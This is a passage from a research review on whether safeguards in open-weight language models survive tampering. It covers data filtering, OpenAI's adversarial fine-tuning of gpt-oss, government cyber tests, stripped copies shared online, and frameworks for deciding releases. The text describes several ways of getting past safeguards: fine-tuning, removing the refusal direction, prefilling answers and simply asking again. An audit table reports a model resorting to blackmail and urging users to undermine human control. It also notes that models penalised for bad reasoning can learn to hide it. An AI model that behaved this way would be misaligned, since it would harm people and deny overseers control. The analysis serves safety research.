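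In an experiment with a 360-million-parameter model, undoing the strongest protection took about ten times as many parameters. Each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, which would hardly deter a determined attacker.

Rosati and colleagues distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to break the safeguard, from security, where an attacker is. Slower training can provide safety by making it harder for honest users to remove a safeguard by accident. They conclude that developers need methods that don't depend on training speed to provide security.

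### Information and recovery time

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing dangerous knowledge from a model doesn't guarantee slow relearning. An attacker can't recover knowledge that isn't there, but may still be able to relearn it quickly.

They measure knowledge by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

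I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about A, and H(A | B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. Suppose a fair coin decides the label of a harmful training example. The released weights hold 1 bit of information about the label if they reveal it, and 0 bits if they are independent of it.

Recovery time is the number of training updates an attacker needs to reduce the loss on the harmful data to a chosen level ε. An information-based guarantee would state that any model holding at most a given number of bits needs at least a given number of updates to recover.

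A model with two weights shows why no such guarantee can work. Its output is a · b · x, where x is 1 or −1, and the attacker wants the output to equal x. The loss is ½(ab − 1)². If the developer releases the model with a = 0, the output is always 0, so it reveals 0 bits about the right answer whatever the value of b. With b = 1, a single update at a learning rate of 1 changes a to 1, and the model is then always right. With b = 0, the gradient is zero for both weights and the model never learns. A guarantee based on information would have to cover both versions, so it could not ensure that an attack takes more than one update.

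### A one-parameter example

Changing the order of the training data can also change recovery time without changing the information. In this example, the model has a single parameter θ, which starts at 0 and is also the model's output. The loss on an example with label y is ½(θ − y)². Training takes three steps at a learning rate of 0.5, so each step moves θ halfway to the current label. Two of the examples are safe and have the label 0. The third is harmful, and a coin flip sets its label to 1 or −1.

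Suppose the label is 1. The attacker later fine-tunes on the harmful example, also at a rate of 0.5, until the loss is at most 0.01. Each update halves the distance to the label and so divides the loss by four. The last row shows the result if a filter replaces the harmful example with another safe one.

| Harmful example | θ during training | Loss at release | Loss after each attacker update | Updates needed | Information about the label |
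|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.383 | 0.096, 0.024, 0.006 | 3 | 1 bit |
| Last | 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031, 0.008 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Filtered out | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125, 0.031, 0.008 | 3 | 0 bits |

When the harmful example comes first, the later safe steps shrink its effect but never erase it. The label can still be read from the sign of θ, as it can when the example comes last. Filtering removes the information completely, yet recovery takes no longer than when training starts with the harmful example.

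Every version here learns at the same speed, so recovery times differ only because the starting losses differ. The two-weight model shows the separate effect of learning speed.

In both examples, learning the harmful task means setting one number, whereas a language model without knowledge of a field has to learn many facts. The mathematics rules out a universal guarantee based on information alone, but filtering may still slow attackers in practice. Rosati and colleagues make the same point and add that a guarantee would also need to limit how fast an attack can progress.

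In BERT-Tiny, a small language model, changing the weights after unlearning without changing the outputs reduced the number of updates needed for recovery from 280 to 25. This result comes from a single comparison.

### The dispute over Deep Ignorance

Deep Ignorance, by O'Brien and colleagues, provides the strongest practical evidence for removing knowledge. Its filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, but Rosati and colleagues argue that this resistance is an artefact of how the released weights happen to represent the model.

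They fine-tuned the strongly filtered and unfiltered models on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions and kept another 100 for testing. They then repeated this after changing each model's weights in a way that altered how it learned but not its initial answers. The table gives averages over three runs of 293 updates, except in the last column, which gives medians.

| Model | Accuracy, training questions | Accuracy, new questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
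|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

On the training questions, the faster version of the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one, while the slower version of the unfiltered model did worse than the filtered model as released. An attacker who fine-tunes only the released weights can therefore misjudge how much filtering helps.

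On new questions, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models narrowed from 14.7 percentage points to 6.0. New questions are the better measure because a model can do well on training questions by memorizing them. But there were only 100 new questions, so each score has a standard error of about five points, and the remaining gap is uncertain.

The comparison also leaves out an unfiltered model changed to learn faster. By the paper's reasoning, a defence is only as strong as its fastest-learning version, so a fair test would compare the fastest version of each model. If the unfiltered model can also be made to learn faster, the true gap may be larger than 6 points.

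All runs used plain gradient descent, and the researchers note that other training methods need their own analysis. The original attack by O'Brien and colleagues trained mainly on text about the filtered subjects, while this one trained on exam questions with their answers, which can teach test-taking as well as biology. On the full test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, slightly above two of the four scores on new questions.

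An earlier test in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* also suggests a real but limited effect. At the highest learning rate tested, the strongly filtered model passed 60% on the biology test after about 126 steps. Llama-3.1-8B took 20 to 66 steps with each of nine other defences, and 10 steps with none. However, the filtered model is a different model from Llama, and the table has no unfiltered version of it for comparison.

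The new results give reason to doubt the size of filtering's advantage, especially against an attacker who prepares the weights before training. They don't support the paper's stronger suggestion that filtering may provide little or no resistance. They also don't measure the difficulty of obtaining the training data, which O'Brien and colleagues expected to be the attacker's main obstacle.

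## Released models: developer tests, government assessments and modified copies

No experiment or proof has shown that any safeguard is sure to last in released weights. Before publishing a model, a developer therefore needs to know what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. OpenAI tested this in detail in 2025, before releasing its reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

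OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered some hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the pretraining data and later trained the models to refuse harmful requests. In a test with known jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b gave safe answers 96–98% of the time. That test used fixed attacks, whereas the attacker that Shah and colleagues trained against the same model succeeded on nearly every request.

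OpenAI expected determined attackers to get past the refusals, so it also modified gpt-oss-120b as an attacker with technical skill, a large computing budget and the ability to collect specialized data might. It first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one version to browse the web and gave it expert data relevant to biological risk. It trained another on cybersecurity contests that involve breaking into practice systems.

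An internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version reached "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The biology version answered written questions well but fell short on complex problems with laboratory procedures. On one test of such problems, every model OpenAI tried scored below 42%, the median for 19 PhD scientists.

Three outside reviewers examined the method: the research organizations METR and SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. Reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent. Outside safety experts also tested the fine-tuned models.

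Most experiments on safeguards measure how hard it is to remove a model's refusals, which TAR, INSEP and similar defences are designed to protect. In this test, OpenAI assumed that refusals could be removed and measured how dangerous the model was without them. A good result therefore means that the stripped model didn't cross the company's danger threshold. It doesn't show how long the refusals would last. The result also applies to the training methods and data of 2025, while the weights will remain available to attackers with better methods and data.

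OpenAI also checked whether the release would give attackers anything new by comparing the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b with other open-weight models on biology tests. On most of the tests, at least one existing model came close. The other models had no web access or extra training, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already get from them. Two of these models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing, and it relied on both for its conclusion.

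When every developer uses this kind of comparison, it can miss a large cumulative increase in capability. If each new model is 10% more capable than the best one already available, no single release looks like a large step, but seven in a row nearly double the starting level.

### The decision to leave the reasoning alone

OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning traces of either model. It had found in earlier research that a model penalized for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them while still misbehaving, and it wanted developers to be able to monitor the traces for signs of misconduct.

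OpenAI chose to avoid training pressure on the model's reasoning, so the traces can contain text that violates its safety policies. The company advises developers not to show them to users unfiltered, but anyone running the model on a private computer can ignore that advice. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in RECAP-trained models, which often wrote unsafe reasoning before a safe answer. They addressed it by rewarding safe reasoning, which is the kind of pressure OpenAI avoided. A developer of open-weight models has to choose between traces that are safer to read and traces that are more likely to reveal what the model is doing.

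### Testing by other developers

Few developers had published anything comparable. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, one from each of ten organizations. Six developers mentioned selecting training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss documentation included tests of deliberate tampering, and no developer mentioned training for tamper resistance. The survey covers only what developers reported, so some may have run tests without publishing them.

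In 2026, the American company Thinking Machines described a comparable test of its Inkling and Inkling-Small models in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Four outside organizations tested the models before release, and the company fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models offered. Thinking Machines states that refusal can't be treated as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model.

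Its simulated attacker seems weaker than OpenAI's. The company describes training the models to comply but doesn't mention training them in dangerous skills. It also publishes no scores to support its conclusion, so outsiders can't judge how close the models came to causing concern.

In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the safety organization Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly delayed a weight release for safety reasons before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

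A two-week delay gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws, but it doesn't make the model's refusals any harder to remove afterwards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A company can enforce that requirement only while it keeps the weights private.

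### The assessment of Kimi K3

Governments have also begun to test open-weight models around the time of release. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026. A week later, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the model's cyber abilities. CAISI (2026) reports two main tests.

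ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

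| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the whole network attack | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps and had been the strongest open-weight model in this area. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. A well-defended company would be much harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

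Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, so an attacker would have had little refusal behavior to remove for this kind of request. The testers could measure its abilities with those safeguards in place, but they had to switch off the safeguards around the American models to measure their full abilities.

The institutes tested the model through Moonshot's service, and the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They therefore did not measure what fine-tuning could add to its abilities or how easily someone could remove its existing refusals. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models, but that people who run it themselves can still get around its safeguards.

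Governments can also be slow to share test results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1, an earlier Chinese model, within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the government for months.

### After the weights came out

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, and from then on it could not withdraw the model or control who used it. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes and contain 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Few people can run a model of that size at home, but companies can run it and sell access.

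*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a small independent study, compared the model on Moonshot's service, which filtered requests, with the published weights on another company's servers, which did not.

| Behaviour | Moonshot's service | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4.0% |
| Resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
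| Tried to persuade a user to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

The unmodified weights still refused most unsafe requests. Much of the hosted model's caution, including most of its over-refusal, came from a filter that someone running the weights doesn't need to use. This is a good reason to test the weights separately rather than rely on scores from a developer's own service.

The differences can't all be due to the filter, because reasoning was on in the first set-up and off in the second. Agarwal acknowledges this and treats neither set-up as showing the worst the model could do. The audit's appendix lists refusal figures that don't match those in its main results, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The audit didn't include fine-tuning the model, removing its refusal direction or writing part of its reasoning.

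### How far open models trail

Weak safeguards matter more as models become more capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, estimates how long open-weight models take to match the cyber abilities of the best closed models.

The institute gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. In the longer simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute therefore estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and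 September 2025.

The estimate rests on two open-weight models and may be slightly too long, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The institute also warns against using the estimate as a forecast, because open-weight developers may take more or less time to repeat the most recent advances. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen.

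Safeguards barely hindered these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. Repeated attempts raise the chance that a model will comply, and making them took no special skill. The model was also cheap to run. AISI estimates that it cost an average of $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for the closed model it matched, on tasks that both models always solved.

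If a hosted model reveals a new kind of attack, defenders have perhaps half a year to prepare before a similar ability is available in a model whose safeguards users can remove.

### Modified copies in circulation

Attackers can use a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and organizations with resources like those of an AI company. If anyone in the more capable groups removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result, ordinary users only have to download it, so the difficulty of the attack matters less once one person has succeeded.

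Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, though they give no exact count. Counting these copies would be hard because people who upload models to Hugging Face need not say which model they started from or what they changed. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the site hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. Existing methods for tracing a model's ancestry would need millions of pairwise comparisons to map a site of that size, and they can't yet handle copies made by merging several models.

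The modified copies work as intended. In a July 2026 pilot test of 27 models with requests related to terrorism, two publicly available copies without safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals. Newer and larger models may be somewhat harder to modify by direction removal, but there is no good evidence that they resist it reliably. Researchers have demonstrated targeted removal in a model with a trillion parameters.

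Evidence of actual harm is strongest for images. Casper and colleagues cite findings that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The Singapore Consensus, a July 2026 report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states more generally that open-weight models are implicated in many misuse incidents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

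This kind of evidence can show that people make stripped models, that others download them and that some use them to cause harm. It can't show which safeguard would have helped. A stripped copy on a public site proves that someone removed the safeguards, but not how long it took or how many others gave up. Download counts don't separate criminals from researchers or from people who find refusals annoying.

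Public collections of modified models reveal direction removal and fine-tuning but not attacks through text, however common those are, because someone who writes a hostile trace or prefills an answer doesn't change the weights. There is also hardly any field experience with training for tamper resistance, because none of the ten developers surveyed reported doing it. The copies in circulation therefore show how easily people remove ordinary safety training, but not whether INSEP or TAR would have slowed them down.

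### What follows for release

The main participants in the debate agree that a capable attacker can remove the safeguards in today's open-weight models. They disagree more about how much evidence a developer should need before releasing such a model.

Casper and colleagues treat the problem mainly as a gap in research. They want developers to test models against many kinds of tampering, including fine-tuning, model editing, merging and compression. There is no standard set of tests, and a narrow one could encourage developers to build safeguards that pass it but fail against other kinds of tampering. They also ask developers to publish their methods and results along with the weights, and point out that some developers' terms still discourage outsiders from testing safeguards in good faith.

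The framework by Tse and colleagues, a joint project of Concordia AI and Z.ai, turns similar ideas into a procedure. Developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning, and should set a lower limit on dangerous capability than for a hosted model. The result places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned copies | Full release of the weights |
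| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further protections | Staged release, access for vetted users, or hosting only |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for a severe harm | Suspended until reassessed |

The green zone is the most important part of the framework, because a model qualifies only if it would be acceptable without its own refusals. This is close to the standard that OpenAI and Thinking Machines applied to their own models. But the framework gives no numerical limits and relies on overall judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Its example of good practice in the yellow zone is the GLM-5.3 release, by a company that helped write the framework.

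Once the weights are public, the only remaining benefits of a staged release are the knowledge gained in the meantime and whatever flaws defenders have fixed. Thinking Machines accepts this and argues that the stages shouldn't lead automatically to open weights. It suggests hosted fine-tuning as one stage, in which customers can adapt a model while the company keeps the weights and can cut off access. Developers could also publish most of a model and keep some layers on their own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part when it is small.

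Open weights have substantial benefits. Organizations can run a model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to a language or profession that large companies neglect, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Safety research benefits too. Thinking Machines points out that researchers discovered shallow alignment and the refusal direction only because they could study open weights. These findings also help attackers, but without them developers might still believe that refusal training changes their models deeply.

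Supporters of openness and more cautious people both see promise in removing dangerous knowledge from the data before training. Bengio and colleagues call careful selection of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release, which fits the results of Deep Ignorance. They add that prevention alone can't be relied on once weights are public, so society also needs to get better at withstanding misuse, for example by patching software faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

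All of this depends on developers choosing to take part. Özcan and colleagues would have developers release more capable models only when there is credible evidence that their risks can be managed. They also describe the main obstacle, which is that one company can publish a model after minimal evaluation even if another considers it too dangerous to release. One developer's caution then delays the release of such a model only until a less careful competitor catches up.
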